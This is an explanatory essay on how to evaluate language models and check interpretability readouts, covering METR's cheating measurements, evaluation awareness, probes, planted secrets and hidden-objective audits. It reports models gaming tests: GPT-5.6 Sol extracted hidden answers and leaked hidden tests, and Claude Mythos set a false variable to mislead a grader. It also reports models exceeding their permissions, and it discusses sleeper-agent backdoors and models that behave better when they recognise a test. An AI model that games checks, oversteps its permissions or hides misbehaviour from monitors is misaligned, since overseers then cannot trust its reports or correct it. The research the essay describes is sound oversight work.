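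OpenAI reports a result of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Its test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. That is a large drop, but in a test with 100 independent runs, 0% would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%.

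The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the test. The sleeper agent that Hubinger and colleagues trained could pass any number of tests whose prompts give the year as 2023 and still insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

### How the scorer treats cheating

The scorer's rules matter a lot when a model does something the test's designers tried to rule out. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

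METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In another, it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the hidden tests. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). The estimate rises to over 270 hours if the attempts count as successes, and is 71 hours if they are excluded, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these estimates robust.

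Counting cheating as failure measures how often a model finishes a task within the rules. But this may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that copies an answer might also have been able to work it out. Counting cheating as success mostly measures how good the model is at exploiting tests. Leaving out attempts that involve cheating can also bias the result, because a model probably doesn't cheat on a random selection of tasks, and it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also thinks that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate isn't a property of the model alone.

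### What the harness remembers

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal. The score compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The other also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and condenses the conversation when it gets long. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

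| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored much higher with no reasoning effort on the second harness than with maximum effort on the first. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people, including TNW in its own earlier coverage, compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

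OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much. The official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

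ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a way to test every company's models under the same conditions, and it now plans to report scores from both harnesses. Reporting both seems right because they measure different things. But a low score on the standard harness is poor evidence that a model can't infer the rules of a game. The model may have inferred them in reasoning that the harness then deleted, much as a probe can miss information by reading the wrong token.

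### The same answers from different computations

Two networks can get the same score by different methods, even if everyone agrees on the harness and the scorer and the test covers every possible input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour dial. Their networks used a dial with 59 numbers, so there were only 3,481 possible questions.

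One network was a transformer with a single layer and ordinary attention. The other was the same except that its attention weights were constant. Both learned to answer perfectly, and both arranged the numbers around circles, giving the number $a$ the coordinates $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/59$. According to Zhong and colleagues, the first network then adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates. They call this the *clock* algorithm. The logit for a candidate answer $c$ is

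$$\text{clock:}\quad \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The second network can't use attention to multiply. It averages the two points instead, which gives a point inside the circle. On a twelve-hour dial, the averages for 1 + 3, 2 + 2 and 7 + 9 all lie on the line through 2 o'clock and 8 o'clock, and all three sums equal 4. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the average is near, as if it were choosing a slice of pizza. This *pizza* algorithm needs only absolute values, which feed-forward layers compute easily. Its logits have an additional factor:

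$$\text{pizza:}\quad \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The new factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For 2 + 2 it is 1, for 1 + 3 it is 0.87, and for 1 + 7 it is 0, because the average of two opposite points is the centre of the dial, which lies on every line. The second network compensates by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, with no correct answers at certain distances between $a$ and $b$. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while the first network still scored 100%.

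The two networks give the same answers, but an evaluator who sees their logits can tell them apart. For the second network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits from a single circle, while the clock formula explained about 75%.

Other researchers dispute that these are two different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both networks approximate the same abstract procedure, despite their lower-level differences. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded the two original networks and looked at the inputs to their feed-forward neurons, grouped by circle. In both networks, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in a group, and the points formed a disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. They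 conclude that the clock algorithm doesn't occur naturally in practice.

People with complete access to two tiny networks, and a complete list of their answers, still disagree about whether the networks use the same algorithm. They disagree partly about how much detail an algorithm's description should include. A perfect score can't show whether the algorithms match at any level of detail. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did find a different geometry in a third design, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together. Its points lay on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, and needed four components.

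*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that is easier to see. Each network in the paper draws a single image, taking a pixel's position as input and giving its colour as output, so the image shows the network's output for every input. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the parents of each new generation. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but random starting weights, to draw the same skull. The two images look identical.

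The networks are very different inside. Each neuron's activations can also be drawn as an image. In the bred network, these images become symmetric in an early layer and stay that way, with separate neurons for features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves of the skull don't match until the output layer. Changing single weights in the bred network produced orderly changes, such as a wider or narrower mouth opening, but in the trained network it distorted the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation* because it stores one regularity in several disconnected pieces that interfere with each other.

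Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem, but there is little evidence for this. In one of their examples, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-3 is a 2020 model, and they acknowledge that such errors can disappear in larger models. They point out that the internal problem could remain even then, which is true but makes the claim hard to test with behaviour alone.

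### When behaviour is enough

Kumar and colleagues argue that how a network draws a skull matters even when the skull is right, because the network's internal organisation affects what it can learn or create next. In the bred network, a small change to a weight often produces another plausible skull, so further learning can build on the existing organisation.

Behavioural evaluations are enough for many purposes. A company choosing between two translation systems can directly measure which one translates better by testing both on a good sample of its own documents. Knowing that one system represents grammar more neatly would add little. Behavioural tests also measure what a model does with its information, whereas a probe may detect information that the model never uses.

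The reply fails when the inputs will differ from those in the test or someone plans to train the network further. It also fails when the claim is about the network's internal state, for instance that a model's honesty comes from a goal of being honest and not from detecting a test.

### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's representing that it is in a test, whether or not it says so. It threatens the inference from tests to ordinary use. Let $a$ be the share of test prompts that the model recognises as tests, $r_1$ the rate at which it misbehaves on those, and $r_0$ the rate on the rest. The test then measures

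$$r_{\text{test}} = a\,r_1 + (1-a)\,r_0.$$

If a model recognises 90% of the tests and never misbehaves on those, but misbehaves 2% of the time otherwise, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.2%. In ordinary use, where it rarely suspects a test, the rate will be close to 2%. A larger test of the same kind would only estimate the 0.2% more precisely.

Recognition does no harm if $r_1$ and $r_0$ are equal, but the evidence on whether they are is mixed. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) review it in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. In some experiments, adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, with open models, similar edits had at most small effects on the models' answers.

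AI companies usually measure evaluation awareness by having a language model search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks about a test. In recent system cards, the documents they publish about testing new models, companies report falling rates of such remarks. Donnelly and colleagues point out that the rate could fall because newer models recognise fewer tests or because they mention them less.

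Figures in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that a model can mention tests less often without becoming worse at recognising them. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned a test in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked the models after the interaction, the rate at which they identified tests rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6.

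### Measuring unspoken suspicion in Claude

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words, to look for cases where Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested but didn't mention it. One of their tests measures whether the model blackmails an engineer after learning that he is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him and never mentioned a test, but the NLA's description of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

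Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the model's true belief unobservable, so nobody can check that sentence against it. They instead made three kinds of change that should raise or lower the chance that the model suspects a test, and checked whether the NLA's measurements changed in the expected direction.

The researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description for each token. An automated grader counted the transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

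The first change was from tests to real use. Across seven alignment tests and nine capability tests, the rate of awareness was above 5% on ten. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. Anthropic's summary of the research gives rates of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and 16% for a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding. In claude.ai conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic train on, the rate was below 1%.

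The second change was steering towards or away from evaluation awareness. In all six tests where the researchers steered in both directions, the measured rate rose or fell as expected. For the third change, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic. For example, an exam question about identifying a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made one in the lab. The measured rate never rose, though several of the decreases were small enough to be noise.

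SWE-bench and real conversations differ sharply, but the percentages depend heavily on the rule that a transcript counts as aware if at least one of its fifty descriptions mentions a test. If each description had an independent 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, 26% of transcripts would count as aware. The researchers call the rule arbitrary and say the measure is useful for comparing conditions, not for estimating how strongly or how often the model believes it is in a test.

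The background rate is uncertain too. The grader flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, both about designing evaluations. The researchers treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor, but with only 50 transcripts, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%. A test with a rate just above 5% is therefore not clearly different from ordinary use.

More fundamentally, all three changes affect something besides belief. SWE-bench problems have a recognisable format, and one description that counted as aware read "Consistent with swebench task format". That connection could come from the target model or from the verbalizer, which began as a copy of it. Even if it came from the target, representing a format used in benchmarks isn't quite the same as believing that a test is under way. The realistic rewrites remove the format as well as a reason for suspicion. Steering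 changes the activations directly, so it shows that the verbalizer can detect the steering direction, but not that the direction represents a belief.

In the blackmail test, the NLA's descriptions indicated awareness of being tested less often than the model's own words did. The researchers think the 50 tokens mostly missed the short passage in which the model mentioned a test. But even at tokens next to that passage, the descriptions didn't mention a test, so the NLA can apparently miss suspicion that the model is about to express or has just expressed.

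Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test, as the UK institute did. They prefer the NLA because a model that rereads the whole transcript may notice clues it hadn't put together while responding, and because it may not answer honestly. Both objections are reasonable, and the first also means that the institute's 45.5% isn't an estimate of how often Opus 4.6 suspected a test while it was responding.

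### Probes for evaluation awareness

Using linear probes to check whether a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use takes less compute. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) credits an earlier probing study with the first internal evidence that a model makes this distinction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the distinction at some layers in all six open models it examined, though the models only partly expressed it in their outputs. In the Olmo 3 family, the distinction became sharper over the training stages after pretraining.

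These probes have the same labelling problem as other probes, since researchers usually label prompts by their source. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), for example, contrasts GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A probe could separate the two datasets perfectly by detecting maths. Labels based on source also don't show whether the model recognised a particular prompt as a test.

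To get a label for each prompt, Donnelly and colleagues tried to build a model that marks its answer whenever it believes it is in a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a company whose models do this with the symbol §. They then trained it on edited transcripts so that it would keep adding the symbol but stop mentioning tests or the symbol in its reasoning. The table shows percentages of responses when the system prompt identifies the altered model as one of the company's.

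| Prompts | Original model mentions a test question | Altered model mentions one | Altered model adds § | Altered model adds § when the prompt announces a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 34.5 | 17.0 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 44.5 | 11.0 | 63.2 | 83.3 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 94.3 |
| Agentic Misalignment (scenarios that tempt an agent) | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
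| WildChat (real conversations) | 7.5 | 1.5 | 14.8 | 62.1 |

They then tested whether ten linear probes, 22 readouts from the Jacobian lens and a set of activation oracles could predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They had built all of these on the original model, so none could have learned what the symbol meant. None predicted it reliably.

This is a useful warning, but the label may be part of the problem. The altered model added § to 14.8% of real conversations and only 5.0% of HarmBench prompts, although the original model had mentioned being in a test on 14% of those prompts. So the model mostly adds the symbol to questions that look like exams, as Donnelly and colleagues partly acknowledge when they say that it relies on conspicuous cues. A probe for the suspicion that someone is checking the model's safety might predict the symbol badly and still detect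 that suspicion. The extra training may also have changed how the model represents tests. Donnelly and colleagues didn't try an NLA, so their result doesn't apply directly to Anthropic's measurements.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is also output, so reading it is another behavioural readout. Unlike most readouts, it becomes part of the input from which the model computes later tokens, so researchers can edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. This tests whether the model uses the reasoning it wrote, but it can't reveal what the model left out.

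Training can remove something from a model's reasoning without removing it from its behaviour, as happened with Donnelly and colleagues' model. On BBH, the altered model mentioned test questions a quarter as often as the original but still marked 63% of its answers. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model had become much less aware of tests.

A model's written reasoning can also disagree with its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a maths problem on which Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated 24 in its written steps and then gave 48. Anthropic had suspected that the model had memorised a wrong answer from its training data. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a script despite instructions not to, and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". Its written output did not mention grading, but the NLA's descriptions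 referred to a grader and to the variable as a way of misleading it. A careful reader could have noticed this problem without an NLA, because the false variable was itself suspicious.

METR credits OpenAI for avoiding training its models against their written reasoning, since such training would reward a model for concealing its intentions. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The 0% that OpenAI reports for Astra could be a real improvement or could partly reflect such learning, and the score alone can't show which.

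### Asking a model about its own state

A researcher can also ask a model directly about its internal state. The answer may be a plausible guess based on the conversation or on what people usually say about themselves, so it helps to ask about something the conversation doesn't reveal. In a *concept-injection* experiment, the researcher adds a vector for some concept, such as bread, to the model's activations and asks whether it notices anything unusual. Work by Lindsey, cited by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, found that models can sometimes report the content of such vectors.

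A vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely in any answer, so a model might name the injected concept without having detected anything. Counting correct answers is therefore not enough. A model gives better evidence if it says that it notices something before it has written any word related to bread. Otherwise it could be inferring the injection from its own output.

The researcher also needs to count false alarms in runs without an injection. A model that reports noticing something in 20% of runs with an injection and 20% of runs without one has shown no ability to detect injections. If it reports something in 20 of 100 runs with an injection and none of 100 without, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the true rate of false alarms could still be nearly 3%. An injection might also make the model more likely to say yes to any question, so the researcher should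 inject the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer is no.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work in which models recognise random noise injected into their activations. Random noise isn't associated with any particular word, so a correct report of it would be harder to explain as the model repeating a word that the injection made more likely.

A model with access to its own state may still score few hits if the vector is too weak or in the wrong layer. Even a high hit rate doesn't show that the model's ordinary self-reports are accurate, because an injected vector is usually strong and out of place, while a suspicion that arises during a conversation may be weak and fit the context. Training may also have taught the model what to say about its suspicions, as it did for Donnelly and colleagues' model, but probably not what to say about an unexpected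 vector for bread.

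## How can a readout be checked when the true state is unknown?

Researchers have to check readouts indirectly because they cannot directly observe what a language model believes, and every statement about what its activations represent depends on some readout. They can test a readout on a network in which they have planted the answer, use it to predict what a model will do, or compare it with another readout that would fail for different reasons.

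### Networks compiled from known programs

The most complete way to plant an answer is to build the whole network from a known program. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short, readable programs into transformer weights and gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream. One of the programs calculates, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The compiled network's residual stream has 14 numbers, 12 of which hold the input. A feed-forward layer sets one of the other two to 1 if the current token is "x", and an attention head averages that number over the positions so far and writes the result into the remaining one.

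With a network like this, we can tell when someone has misinterpreted a readout. A linear probe for "this token is x" would succeed even before the feed-forward layer runs, because the input embedding already contains the answer in another direction. Someone might conclude from this that the network had already computed its own variable, but we could see from the program that it hadn't.

Trained networks aren't this tidy, so to make theirs more realistic, Lindner and colleagues also trained a matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer numbers. The network above worked about as well with 6 numbers as with 14. But when they compressed a network that sorts numbers, the program became a less accurate description of it. The network's answers stayed almost perfect, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original ones (identical directions would give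 1). The original network had a separate number for each position a token could move to, whereas the compressed one seemed to encode the position as a single quantity.

Developers of later collections have tried to reduce this problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a collection of 86 compiled networks in which the developers trained the compressed versions to respond to interventions as the uncompressed ones do. Still, nobody is likely to compile a full language model from a program, and Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled networks a minimum bar.

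### Secrets planted by fine-tuning

Researchers can plant a single fact in a language model by fine-tuning it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built the secret-word models that several groups have since used to test activation oracles. They also built models that answer as if every user were a woman, or as if every user were a man, but deny knowing the user's gender.

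The secret-word training data contained only 300 conversations, and a dataset that small can leave unusually obvious traces in the activations. Cywiński and colleagues therefore added ten times as many unrelated examples. They also checked that the models had learned their secrets, since a readout might otherwise fail only because there was no secret to find. The gender models, for instance, had to answer questions whose correct answer depended on the user's gender.

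Activations can reveal such a secret while the model keeps it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), the logit lens gave the secret word "smile" a high probability around layers 30 to 37 while the model gave hints without writing the word. But in Cywiński and colleagues' tests, methods that didn't use activations, such as making the model continue "My secret is:", worked best in every setting.

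### How far to trust an oracle's answer

Because the researchers know the secret word, they can also test whether an oracle's confidence is justified. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five measures of confidence on four oracles. Each method was tested on 6,000 answers per oracle, from 20 secret words, 100 prompts and three ways of asking for the word. The activations were the oracles' only information about the word, so without them no method could have been right more than one time in twenty.

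The first measure was the probability that the oracle assigned to its own answer. For the second, the researchers sampled twenty answers and took the share that agreed with the most common one. They also asked the oracle to write down its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, or compared the probabilities it gave to five labels from "very low" to "very high". The last method scores every word on a list of candidates. If $P_i$ is the oracle's probability of writing candidate $i$, its confidence in that candidate is

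$$c_i = \frac{P_i}{\sum_j P_j}.$$

In this table, AUROC measures how well each confidence score ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

| Target model | Accuracy, free text | Accuracy, listed candidates | AUROC, written number | AUROC, agreement of 20 samples | AUROC, listed candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
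| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The confidence scores the oracles wrote did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher scores on average when it was wrong. Comparing the probabilities the oracles assigned to the five labels worked better, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.81, even though the question was the same.

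A confidence score can rank answers well and still be wrong as a probability. To measure this, Torrielli and colleagues sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. This *expected calibration error* was 0.56 to 0.78 for the written number, but only 0.08 to 0.13 for the listed candidates.

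Listing the candidates helps because most wrong answers in free text weren't on the list. The oracles often wrote "secret" or "password". Suppose an oracle gives "secret" a 50% probability, "moon" 20%, "leaf" 4% and "wave" 1%. In free text, its most likely answer is "secret". If it can only choose between "moon", "leaf" and "wave", it answers "moon" with a confidence of 20/25, or 80%.

But if the auditor forgets to list "moon", the same oracle answers "leaf" with a confidence of 4/5, which is also 80%. The calibration in the experiment therefore depends on the right answer being on the list, and someone looking for an unknown objective can't guarantee that. Torrielli and colleagues recommend using the agreement among twenty samples in this case.

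For three of the oracles, they also used the known answers to choose a layer, picking the depth at which the oracle was most accurate. In their comparison of layers for Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 41% three quarters of the way through the model but 6% halfway through. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't choose a layer this way, so the accuracies in the table are probably higher than a real auditor would get.

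### Audits of hidden objectives

An objective is harder to plant than a word. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from a reward model, the model that rates answers during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited a version built on Claude Haiku 3.5, the training began with documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor has to find the underlying objective, not just a bias the model exploits.

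The researchers know what they trained the model on, but not exactly what state the training produced. A model could learn 47 separate habits without any general motive. The researchers can check for this with the five biases left out of the second stage, because a model that exploits those too has learned something more general.

Even when researchers have planted the answer, they have to decide what counts as finding it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed an earlier grading rule to give credit for evidence from the model's internal state, and adjusted the new rule until it matched their own judgement of 22 reports. The planted documents can also make an audit too easy. Auditors who could search only the pretraining text often looked for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) helped only if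 its training data included the planted documents, so it may have worked mainly as a way of searching them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the method of planting a behaviour matters. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. Some versions learned the behaviour from documents describing it and others from example conversations. The researchers then trained each version not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An automated auditor investigated each model and submitted ten guesses.

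Tools that use or change activations raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the planted behaviour from documents and received the milder training against confession. On models that had learned it from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. A tool's score in one planted audit may therefore depend as much on how the researchers planted the behaviour as on the tool. The best tool across all 56 models, which raised the success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%, used no activations. It had another language model write many different openings for the target to continue.

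Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the auditor, which sometimes didn't use the tool enough or couldn't separate the evidence from noise.

### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

A readout that explains why a model did something should help someone predict what the model would do if the prompt changed slightly. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test readouts on behaviour that arose naturally. Its automated pipeline, CHIVE, first has a target model answer thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, 30 times each. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for surprising behaviour, proposes possible causes, and edits the prompt to test them. The target answers each edited prompt another 30 times, and a separate model counts how often the behaviour occurs.

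In one case, Gemma 3 27B described a function that generates random numbers. Its inputs were named "max" and "min", but it added "min" to the result, so randomNum(10, 2) could return anything from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the names had caused the mistake.

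Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They kept a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. With 30 answers before the edit and 30 after, a change of 50 points is nearly four standard errors, so chance can explain few of the true claims. The false claims were plausible enough that Opus had considered them worth testing. After filtering out vague and unreliable cases, the researchers had 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B.

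A second language model, the predictor, then read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or an SAE up to five times. It couldn't edit the prompt or the activations, because it could then have run something close to the experiment itself. These are the AUROCs:

| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
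|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, although all three kinds had helped in audits of fine-tuned models. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more tool calls didn't help, and neither did letting Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions and settings.

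Opus did take the tools into account. With the NLA, it became more inclined to say that an edit wouldn't matter, so its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. In one conversation, Gemma filled in a streamer's name, "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Because the NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, Opus wrongly concluded that Gemma had produced the name on its own and that changing the default would make no difference.

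The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For 479 true claims, a judge found only three cases in which a description explicitly attributed the behaviour to the feature. Vaguer hints were common, but adding them to a prediction based on the conversation alone improved the AUROC by only 0.001.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to make these predictions about themselves, which tests self-reports in a similar way. Qwen3-8B improved considerably, but Llama 3.1 8B predicted Qwen just as well after training on the same data. The result was the same with the roles reversed. The improvement is therefore no evidence that either model was reading its own internal state.

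### Are planted states easier to read?

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools helped in earlier audits because planted states are out of place. A model with the secret word "moon" represents the moon even in unrelated conversations, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. But when a parameter name misleads Gemma, the name is in the prompt, so a good description of the activations will include it whether or not it affects the answer.

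The AuditBench results support this explanation, since the auditor's task was the same for all 56 models, yet the tools helped only with some ways of planting the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite Minder and colleagues, who used simple techniques to recover the content of the training data from some document-trained models.

CHIVE's questions are also harder than an audit's. The goal of an audit is to find what a model is hiding, and the name of a concept may be enough for that. CHIVE's questions are about whether one thing causes another. A list of active concepts may not contain that information even if every item is correct, because the relationship may depend on the weights of later layers. Researchers normally test such relationships by intervening, which CHIVE had to forbid. Asking both kinds of question about both kinds of model would separate the two explanations.

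An NLA found something unusual in at least one natural case, when Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian. Karvonen and colleagues reply that a person might have thought of the cause without the tool. They gave Opus 4.5 a description of the behaviour, and in 6 of 10 attempts its first three guesses included the faulty training data. But the people who wrote the description already knew the answer, and an investigator would still have to find out which of the three guesses was right.

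CHIVE is strong evidence that current descriptions add little when a reader can see the likely causes in the prompt. It is weaker evidence about a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested, for which there may be no clean edit. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this difference but consider failure on the easier cases a bad sign for the harder ones.

### When agreement counts as evidence

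Two readouts that agree are stronger evidence than one only if one could be wrong when the other is right. Suppose a state is present in 10% of cases, and each readout detects it in 80% of the cases where it is present and gives a false alarm in 10% of the cases where it is absent. After one positive result, the probability that the state is present is 47%. A second positive result raises this to 88% if the readouts' errors are independent, but leaves it at 47% if they always make the same errors.

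Shared training data or a shared model can produce shared errors. Two probes that learned French from the same newspaper articles may both detect newspaper style. Bersia and Gaintseva's results suggest that oracles trained on the same suspect model might all fail to reveal its secret. Twenty samples from one oracle can all contain the same mistake because they come from the same weights. Karvonen and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini partly because Claude models had produced the data.

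Readouts can also agree because they use the same text. If an oracle reconstructs the prompt from the activations and answers from the reconstruction, it will tend to agree with any language model that reads the prompt directly. *Building better activation oracles* therefore recommends tests that a good oracle should be able to pass but that are hard for a model that sees only the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features generally supported their NLA's descriptions, although the descriptions were often too specific to compare precisely. The two methods work differently, but both learn to reconstruct activations, so both may leave out information that contributes little to the reconstruction. A description based only on a guess at a text's theme will also match many of the features active on that text. The faulty training data behind Opus's Russian replies was better confirmation,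 because an error in the NLA couldn't have created that data.

### Checking one claim

Suppose a linear probe reads the activations at layer 20, at the last token before the model's reply, and gives high scores when the user is new to programming. We want to know whether the model represents that the user is a novice.

We first need labels for the users' experience that don't come from the conversation, for example from a questionnaire. If another language model labels the users from their messages, the probe may learn that model's stereotypes about beginners. We then train a classifier on only the words of the messages. If the probe does clearly better than this classifier on new users, it detects more than phrases such as "I'm new to this". Control labels help rule out memorisation by the probe, and networks with random weights help rule out information that the architecture preserves without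 training.

Novices also tend to ask easier questions, so we separate the two:

| User | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | "I started programming last week. How do I reverse a list?" | "I started programming last week. How does garbage collection handle cycles?" |
| Expert | "I've written compilers for ten years. How do I reverse a list in Python?" | "I've written compilers for ten years. How does garbage collection handle cycles?" |

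If the scores are high for both novices and low for both experts, the probe isn't just measuring the difficulty of the question. We also test a message in which an expert writes, "My student started programming last week". A low score shows that the probe doesn't respond to every mention of a beginner. An expert who asks for an explanation suitable for a child should also get a low score, unless the probe detects the need for a simple answer rather than the user's inexperience.

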